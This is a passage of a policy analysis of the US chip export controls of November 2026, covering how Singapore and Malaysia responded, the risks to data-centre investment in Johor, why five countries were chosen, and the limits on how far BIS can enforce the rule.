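Singapore responded within a day. On 17 November its digital ministry and its trade ministry, now called the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry, said in a joint statement that they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and US officials. The statement, reported in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), also noted the exemption for American companies. This was reassuring because ministers had told Parliament in 2025 that American companies accounted for most of the industry's demand for advanced chips.

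The ministries said they were looking for ways to give Singapore businesses "trusted access" to the technology. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, used the same phrase at a conference in San Francisco, according to Ng's *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (2026). She also repeated that the government would not condone companies using Singapore to break other countries' laws, AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports.

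"Trusted access" has no legal meaning in the rule. It could mean faster licences for known companies, a list of approved buyers, or an exemption for Singapore as a whole. The January 2025 rule at least set out what a government could gain by signing an arrangement with the United States. Singapore now has to negotiate without a published offer. However, Teo and BIS agreed on 17 November to work on practical arrangements, which suggests that Washington is willing to talk.

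Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further that day, speaking to reporters in Manila after a summit of South-East Asian leaders. He said Singapore could help the United States check how companies in the country use their AI chips, and would act firmly against those that used Singapore to get round export controls, Tham reported. His government was also studying what the rule would mean for goods that pass through Singapore's port.

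The offer of checks is consistent with Singapore's refusal to enforce foreign controls, because American officials would still decide whether anyone had broken American law. The checks would also be a fairly small burden, since Singapore has far less room for AI servers than Johor. The harder cases for Washington are servers that passed through Singapore on their way elsewhere or that a Singapore company ordered for delivery to Malaysia, and an inspection in Singapore would find neither.

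### Malaysia complies and objects

Malaysia had begun to respond before the rule appeared. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could do much more than the export permit, because it could let officials find out who was using the chips inside Malaysia.

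On 18 November Johari was in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet the next day. According to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026), he said that Malaysian data centres should comply with the new restrictions, but that Malaysia wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data-centre services to third parties. The rules on third parties matter more to Malaysia because they concern rentals. For example, an operator that rents to a Singaporean reseller needs to know whether the reseller counts as its customer or whether it must treat the Chinese companies behind the reseller as customers. BIS says the limit covers indirect access, which suggests that the Chinese companies count.

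Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. Waiting for that was risky for the operators, because the rule took effect the next day and the 90 days began at once, even if Washington had not yet notified Kuala Lumpur. Industry leaders and economists soon asked the government for clear guidance and practical help, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

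Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim spoke with a different emphasis on 1 December, the day Johari asked Washington for a list of chip importers. He had concerns about the restrictions but said Malaysia also had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. Among those other investors, Chinese companies matter most in the dispute with Washington.

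Anwar's distinction describes Malaysian policy well. Malaysia can let a Chinese company buy land in Johor, build a data centre and fill it with Huawei chips, and the United States has no direct power to stop it. But the American rule does not follow that distinction. Its main exemption is for American companies, and it puts the heaviest burden on everyone else. A Malaysian operator that owns Nvidia servers needs a licence to give Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP, regardless of its government's position on foreign investment.

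The two ministers' statements are compatible if Anwar was talking about who may invest and Johari about who may use American chips. Operators would be wise to follow Johari, because if some of them take Anwar's words as permission to ignore the limit, Washington could treat that as official tolerance of evasion. BIS says in the rule that it may respond to such tolerance with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status for the country under its export rules. Import restrictions would seriously threaten Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States.

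### Investors and lenders reconsider Johor

Mustaffa reported on 25 November that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks in Johor and across the industry. Projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI looked most vulnerable. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom.

That forecast seems too gloomy for data centres already running. If advanced chips use between a tenth and half of the roughly 700 MW that serves the Chinese market, the limit puts 70 to 350 MW at risk, or 5% to 25% of Malaysia's operating capacity. Recommendation systems and small rentals would reduce both numbers. A loss of 350 MW would be painful, but American companies could take over some of the space, and the new rule gives them more freedom to do so than the old caps would have.

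Planned data centres face more risk, because their owners have yet to secure chips, customers or loans. A bank considering a loan for a hall with a Chinese tenant may not know until February 2027 or later whether BIS will license the tenant's servers. BIS could refuse to license chips even for a Malaysian cloud company's hall. A bank can avoid both problems by lending to a landlord with an American tenant, so the rule may push more of Johor's market towards a few American companies. Critics of the January 2025 rule feared the same result.

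Developers cannot keep their Chinese AI business by moving it to another country, because the limit on remote use applies worldwide, but they could move their other business. A European cloud company that needs a licence for Johor may find it easier to build in Japan or India, which are not among the five countries. Malaysia would then lose customers who have nothing to do with China. Approvals of new data-centre investment had already slowed in the third quarter, before the rule, so a fall in the next figures would not by itself show that the rule was the cause.

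### Why these five countries

BIS says in its summary that the five countries have a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, and later in the same document calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, and BIS does not publish the evidence for either. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the lack of a country-by-country account and points out that being a trading or electronics hub does not show that a country tolerates smuggling.

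The public evidence is strongest for Malaysia, where it includes customs seizures and mismatched trade records. Singapore is next, with fraud prosecutions and Megaspeed. For Thailand, there are American suspicions about one company. The public case against Indonesia is weaker, and BIS has given no specific evidence against Brazil.

Megaspeed may explain the Asian part of the list, since it had companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, the four South-East Asian countries BIS chose. But BIS does not name Megaspeed as the reason, and the match could be a coincidence because the four are also large markets where anyone might look for diversion. Megaspeed would not explain why Brazil is on the list.

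The five countries do not include some places that smugglers have reportedly used, such as India and Taiwan. A smuggler who finds Malaysia too difficult could try one of these instead. The BIS rule allows the Commerce Secretary to respond by adding countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

### Whether BIS can enforce it

Bureaucracy Times also asks how much a new licence can achieve if the problem is weak enforcement of the old rules. Diverting chips to China was already illegal. Most of the people charged in American courts allegedly lied to suppliers such as Dell about the buyer or the destination, and people willing to do that may also lie on a licence application. The manufacturer of the Blackwell racks found in Shanghai says they had left Taiwan for Malaysia under an export licence.

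The licence still helps BIS control exports. Before November 2026, a crate of servers addressed to Malaysia looked normal without a US licence. Now a freight company or customs officer can ask for the licence, and a missing one is a reason to stop the crate. BIS will also learn the buyers' names before the chips leave.

The exemption for American companies is an obvious weak point. In one of the US cases, the alleged buyer was an estate agency in Florida. A smuggler could register a company in Delaware, claim to be headquartered in the United States and order servers for a "branch" in Johor. The seller would have to report the shipment, but BIS would have to pick out the suspicious customer from all the reports on Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Requiring American buyers to prove that they run a real business would make this harder.

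Enforcing the limit on remote use will be harder still. It will depend largely on operators telling the truth about their customers because they want BIS to approve their next order. That incentive is strong for a company that buys new chips every year, but weak for one that plans to earn what it can from its existing servers and then close.

BIS has to do all this for data centres around the world with an enforcement budget that was US$55 million a year when CNAS examined it. It must also process licence applications for five more countries and decide on existing Chinese customers by February. If it is slow, honest operators will lose business while smugglers, who do not apply, carry on. The rule is better judged by whether BIS inspectors later find the chips where applicants said they would be than by how many licences BIS grants.
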